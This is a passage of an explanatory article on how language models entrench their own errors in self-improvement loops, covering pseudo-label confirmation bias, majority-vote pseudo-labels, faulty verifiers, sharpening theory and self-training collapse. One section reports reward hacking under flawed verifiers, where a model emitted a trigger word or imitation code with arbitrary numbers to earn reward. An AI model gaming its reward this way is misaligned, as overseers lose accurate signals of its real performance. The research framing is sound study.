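# How language models reinforce their own errors when they improve themselves without outside checks

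## What a self-improvement loop is and how an error becomes fixed in it

A self-improvement loop is a repeated cycle in which a language model produces outputs, some signal selects or scores them, and the result changes the model or the text it reads next. Each pass through the cycle is a round. Developers build these loops because the older method, paying people to write or grade examples, is slow and expensive, and because human grading adds less as models approach the graders' own level. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, count a procedure as self-improvement if it runs without continuous human annotation or correction and each round builds on the outputs of earlier rounds.

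Building on earlier outputs also makes errors dangerous. When a wrong answer passes the selection step, it becomes training material, and the next round starts from a model that gives that answer more often. External verification, a check whose result does not come from the model being improved, can interrupt this cycle. Without it, no step reliably removes the mistake.

### One round, and what it changes

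A round consists of generating, selecting and updating. The model first produces several outputs for each problem, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. A filter then decides which outputs to keep or reward. It may compare the final answer with a known one, count votes among the attempts, or have the model grade them. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats all of these as versions of one generate-then-filter mechanism, in which the quality of the filter is the bottleneck.

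The simplest update is to fine-tune the model on the kept outputs. This adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it becomes more likely to produce those texts. STaR, an influential method from 2022, samples written-out reasoning from the model, keeps whatever reaches the known correct answer, fine-tunes on it, and repeats. Plain fine-tuning treats any wrong solution among the kept outputs the same as a correct one, so the purity of those outputs (the share that are correct) matters a great deal.

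Reinforcement learning trains a model on scored outputs, including those that score badly. In a common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model answers the same problem several times and a verifier gives each answer a reward of 0 or 1. Each answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose six answers out of nine earn a 1. The average is 0.67 and the standard deviation 0.47, so each of the six gets an advantage of about +0.71 and each of the other three about −1.41. The algorithm has no information about which answers are good except the verifier's rewards. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts,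 including mistakes.

A system can also improve itself without changing its weights. An agent, which is a language model running in a loop with tools and often a memory, can write down a lesson from a failed attempt or save a procedure for reuse, then read that text before the next task. A person can delete an error from the text, which nobody can do with an error spread across the weights, but until then the agent may read it again before every task. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) argue that such errors can spread further than errors in weights, because developers can roll back a bad weight update, whereas a corrupted skill in a shared library spreads to the many agents that use it.

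### Where the verdict comes from

The signals that drive these loops differ in how much they depend on the model. A proof checker such as Lean depends on it least, because it accepts a formal proof only if every step follows, regardless of the model's habits. But Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the original problem, so if the model also translated the problem into that statement, a mistranslation can pass.

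The next kind of check compares the model's answer with a reference answer that somebody else supplied. Checkers of this kind err mostly by rejecting correct answers. On mathematics, Gupta and Joshi report a precision of at least 0.99, so nearly every answer the checker accepts is correct. They report an average recall of only 0.86 to 0.93, because a checker that matches text may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. Independent tests, which run a program and compare its behaviour with expectations the model had no part in setting, tend to err by accepting incorrect programs. When researchers expanded the tests of HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, 80-fold, measured pass rates fell by as much as 28.9%.

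Tests that the model writes itself are only partly independent of its errors. If the model misreads the task, it can build the same misreading into both the program and the test, and the program then passes. A vote among the model's own answers takes the most frequent answer as correct, which protects against an unlucky sample but not against a mistake the model usually makes. The least independent check is the model's own judgement, because the same weights that produced an answer also grade it.

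Which answers a check gets wrong matters more than how many it gets wrong. A text-matching checker that expects "1/2" rejects "0.5" whether or not the model can handle fractions. But a model that grades its own work tends to miss the same errors it tends to make, so the wrong answers that pass are disproportionately ones it already favours, and the next round trains on them.

Chen and colleagues find that demonstrated self-improvement is strongest when the signal comes from a proof checker or running code, and weakest when it comes from the model's own confidence. They call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law, which seems appropriately cautious. Proof checkers and test suites exist mainly in mathematics and programming, where progress is also easiest to measure, so the subject matter may explain some of the pattern.

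A self-improvement loop can be fully automated and still have an outside check. Yang and colleagues allow verifiers, teacher models and reward models inside a self-improving system, provided the loop runs by itself. A theorem-proving loop, for example, can run overnight with nobody present and still have a thoroughly external check. Other loops include people. In *CARE* (2026), a system for customer-service agents in production, a separate frontier model diagnoses the in-house model's failures and a person approves each new version. The paper's reason is that a model diagnosing its own failures would reinforce its own errors. A second model is only a partial substitute for an outside check, since different models share many of their mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier models acting as judges are worth only about two independent votes.

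### Confirmation bias

The problem is older than language models. Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. In one standard technique, the network labels the unlabelled examples itself, then trains on these "pseudo-labels" as if they were correct. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, use "confirmation bias" to mean a network's overfitting to its own incorrect pseudo-labels. The network becomes more confident in its wrong predictions and tends to resist later change.

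They measured this on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, giving the network true labels for only 500. Naive pseudo-labelling ended with an error of 52.44%. A network of the same design trained only on the 500 labelled images reached 43.64%, so the unlabelled images quite possibly made things worse, though the two results came from somewhat different settings and different evaluation sets. During training with pseudo-labels, the network's certainty about its wrong predictions rose steeply.

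Two changes reduced the error. Mixup, which discourages extreme confidence by training on blends of two images and their labels, brought it down to 32.10%. Combining mixup with a rule that every batch of 100 images must include at least 16 with true labels, instead of the usual one or so, brought it down to 13.68%. So the network did best when it had a steady supply of correct labels from outside, even though that supply was small.

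Having fewer true labels made the bias worse. With 4,000 true labels, naive pseudo-labelling reached an error of 11.40%. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) reports the same dependence on the number of labels. It also reports that there are usually more wrong pseudo-labels early in training, and that later training corrected them only slightly. A language model starts its loop with far more prior knowledge than an image classifier with 500 labels, so the mechanism carries over but these percentages don't.

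### Nine answers to one question

Take a single question. The model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one popular wrong answer the other 60%. Nobody has an answer key, so the loop samples nine answers and takes the majority as the pseudo-label. The wrong answer wins whenever it turns up at least five times, and the chance of that is

P(wrong label) = Σ (k = 5 to 9) C(9, k) · 0.6^k · 0.4^(9−k) ≈ 0.73

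where C(9, k) counts the ways of picking k answers out of nine. Suppose the vote does go that way, and training on the label raises the wrong answer's share from 60% to 80%. In the next round the same sum, with 0.8 and 0.2 in place of 0.6 and 0.4, comes to about 0.98. The right answer had better than one chance in four of becoming the label at the start. Now it has about one in fifty, and the model has received no new information about the question in between.

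*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle in loops that reward agreement with the majority. When the most common answer is wrong, answers that match it earn the reward and correct answers earn nothing. The wrong answer's share grows, so the next wrong label has a larger majority behind it. Under GRPO, the cycle can also reach a point where learning on the question stops. When all nine sampled answers agree, they earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the question no longer changes the weights. If the wrong answer's share is 80%, all nine samples give it about 13% of the time; at 95%, they do so about 63% of the time. By then the error is more or less fixed, because correct answers have become too rare to turn up in the sample and the wrong ones get a perfect score.

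Drawing more than nine samples makes the wrong answer more likely to win here. With 101 samples, it wins about 98% of the time in the first round. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general version for questions with two possible answers. They split the error of a majority label into two parts. The first is the variation that comes from drawing a finite sample, which shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. The second is the bias that exists when the model's most likely answer is wrong, which does not shrink. If the model is right on a share ½ − γ of its attempts, or fewer, a vote among m samples yields the wrong label with probability at least 1 − exp(−2mγ²), which approaches certainty as m grows. The error can't be detected from the votes alone, because a decisive wrong majority looks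 the same as a decisive right one.

If the shares in the example above are swapped, so that the model is right 60% of the time, the loop assigns the right label with probability 0.73, then 0.98, and the model becomes reliably right. This is how voting loops can raise scores. The overall effect depends largely on how many questions the model initially gets right more than half the time, and *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* found that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty. Real training also mixes many questions, and training on one can correct errors on another. Wang and colleagues saw models come to solve some problems that the initial vote had got wrong.

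### Random mistakes, plateaus and declines

The wrong label in this example differs from ordinary noise. Ordinary noise would come from a filter that has the reference answer but, through a bug, reverses its verdict at random 20% of the time. This filter accepts and rewards 80% of correct outputs (its true-positive rate) and 20% of wrong ones (its false-positive rate). Over many samples the reversals average out, so training still pushes the model towards the right answer, only more weakly. The gap between the two rates, 0.6, stays the same whatever the model does.

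The vote, by contrast, becomes a worse filter as the model gets worse. When the model is wrong 60% of the time, a right answer earns the reward about 41% of the time and a wrong one about 83%. (These rates are higher than the 27% and 73% chances of each winning the vote, because each answer votes for itself.) The gap between the right answer's rate and the wrong answer's is −0.42, and because it is negative, training pushes the model toward the wrong answer. Once the wrong answer's share reaches 80%, the gap is −0.93.

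In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the distinction. They trained two models, with 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can always compute the correct answer, and deliberately introduced errors into the verifier. Moderate random errors slowed training but had little effect on final performance. Some drastic systematic errors, which depend on a property of the question or the output, did the same. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, one model switched to Chinese and kept improving.

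Wrongly accepting answers did lasting damage. In one version, the verifier accepted any output that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report that 85.6% of answers were correct with a sound verifier, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python". With "Certainly", the model began with that word and mostly still did the sum. With "python", it wrote imitation program code and put an arbitrary number in the output.

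In a plateau, the model's true performance stops improving with further training but doesn't fall, while in a decline it drops below a level the model had already reached. A plateau requires only a reward that is easy to earn without doing the task better. When Egashira and colleagues had the verifier accept near misses, it was passing almost every wrong answer by about step 50, so training on the reward could then improve the model very little. A decline also requires a conflict between the reward and the task, so that earning the reward means doing the task worse.

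Without outside checks, a loop's accuracy can barely improve or even decline. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), a closed self-training loop stayed consistent with its own evidence while its accuracy on external data remained nearly flat. Random independent verification raised final accuracy to 0.990, which was 0.452 higher than in the closed loop. Wang and colleagues report a run on hard competition problems in which agreement among the answers approached 100% while accuracy fell to zero.

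The verifier's initial error rate is a poor guide to which of these will happen. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses the verifier accepted by allowing errors in only one direction. Fewer wrong answers passed at the start, but the outcome was worse, apparently because training now pushed the estimates consistently too high or too low. Random errors can also do harm. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.02% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, compared with 75.85% without noise, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed.

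Plateaus and declines also respond differently to repair. Egashira and colleagues alternated the faulty verifier with an exact one. Where training had plateaued, using the exact verifier on one step in ten mostly restored normal progress. Where training had collapsed, occasional use of the exact verifier only slowed the decline, and they had to use the exact verifier on every second step to prevent it.

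## Estimating before training whether a loop can improve the model

A developer can estimate fairly easily whether the first round will help, although a filter's starting error rate is a poor guide to where a long run ends. The estimate takes three numbers: the model's accuracy, a, which is the share of its outputs that are correct; the filter's true-positive rate, t; and the filter's false-positive rate, f. The developer can measure all three on a modest set of problems with known answers, without training on those problems.

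### Purity

Suppose the model writes 100 outputs for a question. About 100a of them are correct, and the filter keeps 100at of those. Of the 100(1 − a) wrong outputs it keeps 100(1 − a)f. The purity of what remains is

purity = at / (at + (1 − a)f)

Training on the kept outputs should help only if their purity is higher than the model's accuracy, a. Dividing both sides by a gives t > at + (1 − a)f, which simplifies to t > f for any model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the filter only has to accept correct outputs (at rate t) more often than wrong ones (at rate f).

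A filter can therefore be useful even if it rejects most correct outputs. Starting from a = 0.5, a filter that accepts 30% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones reaches a purity of 0.75, while one that accepts 95% of correct outputs and 90% of wrong ones reaches only 0.51. The strict filter requires more sampling because it keeps only one output in five. Purity is quicker to calculate from the ratio of correct to wrong outputs, which the filter multiplies by t/f. This factor is 3 for the strict filter and about 1.06 for the lenient one.

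Suppose the filter works reasonably well on 80% of a mixed set of questions. On the other 20%, it makes the same mistake as the model, as can easily happen when a model grades itself, and wrong answers pass more often than correct ones.

| | Ordinary questions | Shared misconception |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions | 80% | 20% |
| Accuracy, a | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| True-positive rate, t | 0.9 | 0.4 |
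| False-positive rate, f | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Purity of kept outputs | 0.82 | 0.16 |

If training moves the accuracy on each question to the fraction of its kept outputs that are correct, average accuracy rises from 0.54 to 0.69, but accuracy on the misconceived questions falls from 0.30 to 0.16. Measuring the filter on all the questions together wouldn't reveal this drop, because the combined rates, t = 0.84 and f = 0.48, look safe. The acceptance rate wouldn't reveal it either, because the filter keeps 75% of the outputs on the misconceived questions and only 66% on the ordinary ones.

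Repeating the round with the same rates raises accuracy on the ordinary questions to 0.93 and then 0.98, and lowers it on the misconceived ones to 0.08 and then 0.04. Average accuracy rises and levels off at 0.80, where the model gets every ordinary question right and every misconceived question wrong.

Real rates can change between rounds, as they did in the nine-answer vote, and a judge's scores can become less accurate once a model is trained on them, so a developer should measure t and f again after each round. The developer should also measure them separately for each topic and difficulty level, and for questions where the model's most frequent answer is wrong. Ten outputs on one question tend to share the same mistake, so adding questions improves these estimates more than adding outputs per question.

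### The generation-verification gap

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured this kind of gain in real models. It defines the generation-verification gap as the average score of the model's outputs after filtering or reweighting, minus the average score before. When outputs are either right or wrong and the filter either keeps or rejects them, the gap on a question is its purity minus its accuracy. The gap in the example above is 0.15, which combines a gain of 0.22 on the ordinary questions with a loss of 0.14 on the others.

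A positive gap is necessary but doesn't guarantee improvement. The model's outputs also have to vary, because a filter can't choose between identical answers. And training has to reproduce the filtered outputs faithfully. If it falls short by ε, the gain in accuracy is at least the gap minus ε.

Song and colleagues measured the gap by drawing 128 answers per question from models that had not been fine-tuned, then having each model grade its own answers. On GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), medium and large models had a positive gap when they reasoned in writing before grading. The smallest models had a zero or negative gap under nearly every grading method, although they could solve some of the problems.

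The gap depended heavily on the type of task. On trivia questions, it was below one percentage point for every model size, although the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2 answered 41% correctly. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either has a fact or lacks it, and that checking an answer requires the same fact as giving one. In the formula, t and f are almost equal.

Even when a task is easy to check in principle, the model itself has to be able to do the checking. A finished Sudoku grid is far easier to check than to fill in. On 288 small puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8%, and filtering by its own judgement raised that to 25.8%, but the 7-billion-parameter model solved 2.1% and gained nothing. Song and colleagues think most models had probably seen far more checking of mathematics than of Sudoku in their original training.

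For open-ended work such as essays or advice, a developer can't calculate the gap without a score that represents quality. If the model supplies that score, the gap mostly measures the model's agreement with itself.

Measuring the gap also helps detect misleading improvements. Two of the models gained more accuracy in the first round than their gap allowed. Song and colleagues traced the extra gain to the models learning to format their answers the way the scoring program expected.

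Combining checks can widen the gap. For the largest Qwen-2 model, the best single grading method gave a gap of 2.51 points, and keeping only the answers that passed all three methods raised it to 3.65. If two checks make independent mistakes, their t/f ratios multiply, so two checks with a ratio of 3 have a joint ratio of 9. But on the misconceived questions the ratio is 0.44, and requiring answers to pass a second check with the same misconception lowers it to about 0.20.

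### Sharpening

It isn't obvious why a model should be better at choosing among its answers than at producing them. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) start from the data-processing inequality, a result in information theory that processing data cannot add information to it. On this view, self-training can't add knowledge, but it can make the model's existing knowledge easier to reach, which they call sharpening.

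A model can sometimes find a more likely answer than greedy decoding produces by sampling several answers and comparing their probabilities. Suppose a model begins its answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A it has ten equally likely ways to continue, so each complete answer that starts with A has a probability of 0.06. After B it has only one, so that complete answer has a probability of 0.4. Greedy decoding, which picks the most likely next word at each step, starts with A and so misses the more likely B answer. Finding the most likely complete answer can be extremely hard in general, but calculating the probability of an answer the model has already written takes little compute. Here, nine samples would include the B answer about 99% of the time, and comparing probabilities would identify it as the most likely.

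The simplest self-reward in Huang and colleagues' account is the log-probability the model gives to the complete answer. One version of the method samples many answers to each prompt, keeps the most likely one and fine-tunes on it. Another uses reinforcement learning, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. The exact solution to this second version raises each answer's original probability to the power 1 + 1/β, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If the model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, a β of 1 raises the first to 69%, and a β of 0.1 raises it to 99%.

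The guarantees on how many samples this takes assume coverage, meaning that the most likely answer has a reasonable chance of turning up in the samples. Huang and colleagues measure coverage by the average of 1 divided by the probability of the most likely answer, which is 2.5 in the example. They prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples any such method needs grows in proportion to this average. The guarantees also assume that some setting of the model's weights can reproduce the sharpened behaviour. The basic reinforcement learning version further assumes that the most likely answer beats the runner-up by a fixed margin.

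Under these assumptions, the theorems show that the trained model will give the original model's most likely answer nearly every time. They neither assume nor show that this answer is correct. If the 60% answer is wrong, successful sharpening lowers accuracy from 40% to about 1%. Concluding that sharpening improves the model requires the separate, empirical claim that a model's most likely answers tend to be its best.

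Huang and colleagues tested that claim by drawing 50 answers per prompt and keeping the most likely one. This beat a single random draw for every model and task they tried, but it beat greedy decoding only for some. Drawing more samples made the results worse when the model was weak at the task, and when the most likely answers were short and skipped the reasoning. After fine-tuning, the small model Phi-3.5-Mini was 19% more accurate than its greedy baseline on MATH and 1.8% more accurate on GSM8K. Those figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, which can't be identified without known answers.

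They also found that correct answers had higher log-probabilities than wrong ones for every model and task. But this comparison pools answers to all the questions, and easy questions tend to have answers that are both likely and correct. That alone could produce the pattern, even if log-probability were useless for choosing between two answers to the same question.

### Fitting a ceiling to the first few rounds

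If the gap drives improvement and shrinks as the model improves, how fast it shrinks should indicate where the loop will stop. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) models this with a pair of equations.

They measure ability by uncertainty, the negative log-probability of an answer, so lower is better. The solver's uncertainty, S, is the average for an ordinary sampled answer. The verifier's uncertainty, V, is the average for an answer that the model selects from several of its own, by discarding those it grades poorly and then taking the one with the lowest uncertainty per token. The gap is G = S − V. With τ for training time in epochs, and α, β, k and b as constants to fit, the model is

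dS/dτ = −α(kG − b)

dV/dτ = −β(kG − b)

Sun and colleagues assume that α is larger than β, so the solver catches up with the verifier. The gap then decays exponentially to b/k, and the solver's uncertainty levels off at

S(∞) = S(0) − (α / (α − β)) · (G(0) − b/k)

Suppose S starts at 10 and V at 6, with α = 0.3, β = 0.1, k = 1 and b = 1. The gap then shrinks from 4 to 1, and S settles at 10 − 1.5 × 3 = 5.5. After about 17 epochs, the gap is within 0.1 of its final value, and further training is mostly wasted. A developer would run a few epochs, fit the constants, and use them to estimate how far the model can improve and when to stop training.

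The exponential curves fitted to ten epochs of training the small model Phi-4-mini matched the measured uncertainties closely, with an R² above 0.9 (1 would be a perfect fit). But an exponential with a free starting point, rate and final level will fit almost any curve that falls and flattens. A stronger test would be to fit the curves to the first four epochs and predict the other six.

A bigger problem is that the ceiling applies to uncertainty, which also falls when a model becomes confidently wrong. The gap is also almost guaranteed to be positive, because choosing the least uncertain of several answers will usually give lower uncertainty than drawing one at random, whether or not the model can recognise a correct answer. Because Sun and colleagues assume that solver and verifier both improve, their equations can't produce a decline.

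In the experiments, accuracy did rise as uncertainty fell. Phi-4-mini went from 30.3% to 45.1% on MATH and from 73.4% to 88.5% on GSM8K, measured on the problems used in training. Replacing some of the model's selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model that scores 60.5% and 91.2% on the same two sets, added about 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini on MATH and 3.4 points for a second small model, Llama-3.2-3B. On GSM8K, where both small models were already close to DeepSeek-V3's accuracy, the replacement raised one model's accuracy by 0.1 points and lowered the other's by 0.8. This is expected from the purity formula, because the purity of unfiltered outside answers is the accuracy of their source.

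Earlier training also affects how much a model can still gain. Sun and colleagues compared versions of one small model at different stages of training. The fitted rate of solver improvement, α, was 146 for the version with the least prior training and 16 for one that had already been through reinforcement learning. A gap measured on a base model is therefore a poor estimate of the gap for the fully trained version.

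### Guarantees and limits for a closed loop

The sharpening theory covers a single pass. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, extend it to repeated rounds, in which each new model supplies the log-probability reward for the next. They prove that after T rounds, the share of prompts on which the model gives its own likeliest answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most about

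(1 / (γδ√n)) · [1/√c + √κ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)]

Here n is the number of samples per round. κ is the coverage measure from the sharpening theory, applied to the starting model, so a large κ means the model spreads its probability thinly. c is the smallest probability that any model in the run gives to its most likely answer on any prompt, and γ is the smallest margin, in log-probability, between the most likely answer and the runner-up. Only the second term in the brackets depends on T, and it shrinks exponentially as T grows. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor starting model.

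The bound supports a weaker conclusion than that. Since c covers every prompt and every round, including the start, κ is an average of numbers no larger than 1/c, so it can't exceed 1/c either. The term that vanishes is therefore never larger than the term that stays. Even unlimited rounds can at most halve the bound, because a poor starting model also keeps c small. Leaving the starting model out of the definition of c would avoid this, but the proof would then have to hold with that definition.

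A developer can't check the assumptions beforehand either, because c and γ have to stay above zero throughout the run. The bound is also close to useless for long texts. Fu and colleagues point out that if the most likely next token never has a probability above some value below 1, the probability of the whole text shrinks exponentially with length. At 0.9 per token, the most likely 500-token text has a probability of about 10⁻²³ at most, and no loop could draw enough samples to compensate. Huang and colleagues reduce the problem with a version of their theory that accepts answers almost as likely as the most likely one. The problem is also smaller for short numerical answers.

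As with sharpening, what converges is the model's confidence in its own most likely answer, so a model can satisfy the guarantee while its confidence in a wrong answer rises from 60% to 99%. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds do not fit any outside preference, but they are wrong to describe their result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its biases.

There are also arguments that a closed loop can't keep improving. Chen and colleagues describe a result by Zenil in which outputs lose variety and errors grow if the share of training signal that comes from outside shrinks to zero. They also describe a proof that a system revising itself internally a finite number of times stays within the class of computations it could already perform. That proof depends on its modelling assumptions, and it concerns what kinds of problem a system could ever solve, so it has little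 bearing on whether test accuracy can rise from 54% to 80%.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. If a model gives the right answer to a question 60% of the time, anyone can already identify that answer by sampling repeatedly and taking the most frequent one. Training the model to always give that answer raises its accuracy on the question to 100% without adding information. The loss of variety in Zenil's result is also much the same as what Fu and colleagues count as success, because in both the model's probability concentrates on one answer. For an arithmetic problem, that is harmless if the answer is right. For a story or a piece of advice, where many different answers are good, it is a loss even if the remaining answer is a good one.

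A third position, which Chen and colleagues attribute to Schaul, is that a closed system can master any ability if its feedback is informative and aligned with the goal, its experience is broad enough, and it has enough capacity. This is compatible with the other results, but the whole difficulty is in meeting the first condition. For a loop that filters its own answers, aligned feedback means t > f on every kind of question, and the model can't establish that by consulting itself.

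For questions with short answers, a developer can estimate the most that pure sharpening could achieve by sampling many answers to each test problem and counting how often the most frequent answer is correct. If the model is right 54% of the time on a single attempt and its most frequent answer is right on 80% of problems, a loop can gain up to 26 percentage points. If the two figures are close, more rounds won't help much without an outside signal. The estimate can be too low because practice on one question sometimes helps with another. Developers can look for that extra gain on problems that the starting model almost never solves.

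## Training on outputs that nothing has filtered

A loop without a filter trains on every output, right or wrong. In the purity formula, both acceptance rates are then 1, so the purity of the training text equals the model's accuracy and the formula predicts no change. In practice, the simplest loops tend to do slightly worse, with accuracy either slipping a little or holding steady while the model grows more confident. Loops that also move to harder problems each round vary far more, from large gains to complete failure.

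### Continuing pre-training on the model's own text

Earlier research disagreed about what happens when a model trains on its own unfiltered outputs. Papers reporting self-improvement mostly used capable models, careful prompts and filters, and measured performance on tasks, while papers reporting collapse mostly used small models that wrote freely, and measured how well those models still predicted their original training text. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, separated these factors by training capable models on their own outputs without careful prompts or filters, and taking both measurements.

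The researchers used two OLMo-2 models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, because the developers publish the text they trained them on. In each round, the model wrote one billion tokens, and the researchers continued its pre-training (the general training on raw text that comes before fine-tuning) on that text. The model wrote each text either from scratch or as a continuation of 3 or 64 tokens of real text. The table gives the average score on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and the perplexity on the original corpus. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.

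| Model and prompt | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Perplexity, start to round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, no prompt | 59.9 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 58.6 | 11.04 to 11.84 |
| 7B, 3 tokens | 59.9 | 59.2 | 58.7 | 58.4 | 11.04 to 11.99 |
| 7B, 64 tokens | 59.9 | 59.8 | 59.5 | 59.0 | 11.04 to 12.01 |
| 13B, no prompt | 65.3 | 64.5 | 64.2 | 63.6 | 9.61 to 10.24 |
| 13B, 3 tokens | 65.3 | 64.6 | 64.0 | 63.1 | 9.61 to 10.07 |
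| 13B, 64 tokens | 65.3 | 64.0 | 63.9 | 63.6 | 9.61 to 10.12 |

The average score fell in every round of every run. Nakamura and colleagues call this model collapse, a strong term for losses of 0.9 to 2.2 points. The losses varied by benchmark. Without a prompt, the 7B model's score on Natural Questions, which tests factual knowledge without offering answer choices, fell from 29.0 to 26.0, while its score on the multiple-choice exam MMLU fell only from 59.8 to 59.4.

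They also tried filtering by perplexity for one round with the 7B model. The model wrote three billion tokens, and in separate versions they kept the third that was most predictable to the model, the middle third or the least predictable third. The averages were 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5 respectively, none above the starting score. Keeping the most predictable text is roughly similar to sharpening, but the probability a model assigns to a passage of free text is weak evidence of whether the passage is true.

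To check that their training settings weren't to blame for the decline, the researchers ran the same procedure on a billion tokens of real text. This raised the 7B model's average to 60.6 or 66.3, depending on the corpus. For the 13B model, real text only prevented the loss, with averages of 65.3 and 65.1. The control results also include an apparent second run of the first 7B round without a prompt, which scored 59.7 instead of 59.5. Differences of a few tenths therefore mean little, although a decline in all six runs is harder to attribute to chance.

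Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the decline is inherent in naive self-training, and that reported successes probably come from human-designed pipelines that bring in outside intelligence. Their experiments support the first claim for the procedure and model sizes they tested. They infer the second by elimination, because they never removed the human-designed parts from a successful pipeline to see what happened.

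### Where the overconfidence comes from

In theory, an unfiltered loop needn't drift at all. Suppose a model answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. Training on A raises A's score relative to B's by an amount proportional to 0.4, and training on B lowers it by an amount proportional to 0.6. The samples contain A 60% of the time and B 40%, so the average push is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. In general, for a model that gives output y the probability p(y),

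E[∇ log p(y)] = Σ p(y) · ∇p(y)/p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* derives the same result from the training loss. When a successor R trains on text from a model Q, its expected loss is H(Q) + KL(Q‖R). H(Q) does not depend on R, and KL(Q‖R) measures how far R differs from Q, so the loss is lowest when R is an exact copy of Q.

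Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, looked for the features of an ordinary loop that break this cancellation. In their standard loop, the small model Qwen3-1.7B answered 3,000 trivia questions, trained on its own answers for two passes through the data, and repeated the process for five rounds. They tested it on 600 separate multiple-choice questions and ran the main comparisons three times.

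Accuracy fell only slightly, from 57.3% to 56.7%. Any rise in confidence was harder to measure, because the model's average confidence was already 96.3% before the loop began. Sumit and colleagues therefore divided the starting model's scores by a single number, the temperature, chosen so that its average confidence matched its accuracy. When they applied the same temperature after the fifth round, average confidence was 4.9 percentage points above accuracy. Accuracy on the 20% of questions where the model was most confident fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

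Two common design choices explain the drift. One is top-p sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens that together reach a set probability, here 95%. If one token has a probability of 96%, the sampler always picks it, and the model trained on that output learns to give it a probability above 96%. The sampler had only one token to choose from in 73% of cases at the start and 90% after five rounds, because the model became more confident.

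The other is that the loop drew one answer per question and trained on it twice. By the second pass, the model had already moved towards that answer, so the answer was no longer a fresh sample from the model and the cancellation argument no longer applied.

To separate the causes, Sumit and colleagues removed each one and tracked entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many next tokens and low when it is nearly certain of the next one. The table shows what fraction of its entropy the model kept each round on the answers it generated, and how far its confidence on the test questions ended above or below its accuracy.

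| Loop | Entropy kept per round | Confidence minus accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: two passes, top-p | 79.5% | +4.9 |
| No truncation (one run) | 85.6% | +2.6 |
| Random half of the answers, two passes | 88.1% | −0.3 |
| All answers, one pass | 94.4% | −1.7 |
| One pass, no truncation (one run) | 100.3% | −7.3 |

Entropy stayed flat when both causes were removed, as predicted. Sumit and colleagues attribute most of the sharpening to repetition, but a single pass also halves the number of training steps. The loop that trained on half the answers twice took as many steps as the single-pass loop and achieved more than half of the improvement, so part of the harm from fitting each answer twice comes from the extra training.

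The loop that kept its entropy also ended 7.3 points underconfident on the test questions, so stable entropy on a model's own answers doesn't guarantee calibrated confidence elsewhere. The loop could still have damaged the model's knowledge even though accuracy stayed flat, because the test may have been insensitive to what the model learned. The training questions were trivia and the test questions came from exams, and accuracy was still only 56.9% when the researchers replaced half of the model's answers with correct reference answers.

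Selecting answers by the model's own confidence made the model overconfident again. In one run, training on the more confident half of the answers left it 4.6 points overconfident, while training on a random half left it almost calibrated. The more confident answers have lower entropy, so selecting them speeds up the sharpening.

Temperature rescaling can undo a shift in overall confidence without new labels. Sumit and colleagues chose a new temperature each round so that the model's average entropy on unlabelled questions matched that of the calibrated starting model. In the loop that mixed in reference answers, which had ended 19 points underconfident, this cut the calibration error (the typical gap between confidence and accuracy) from 0.192 to 0.074. The method requires a starting model calibrated with labels, and it can't restore the accuracy of the model's most confident answers. An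 easier precaution is to train on each answer once and sample without truncation.

### Error avalanches in arithmetic

Both of these loops kept the difficulty of the material roughly constant. An unfiltered loop can improve a model if each round moves to slightly harder problems. For example, a model that has learned to add 16-digit numbers may already add most 17-digit numbers correctly, and training on its 17-digit answers then prepares it for 18 digits.

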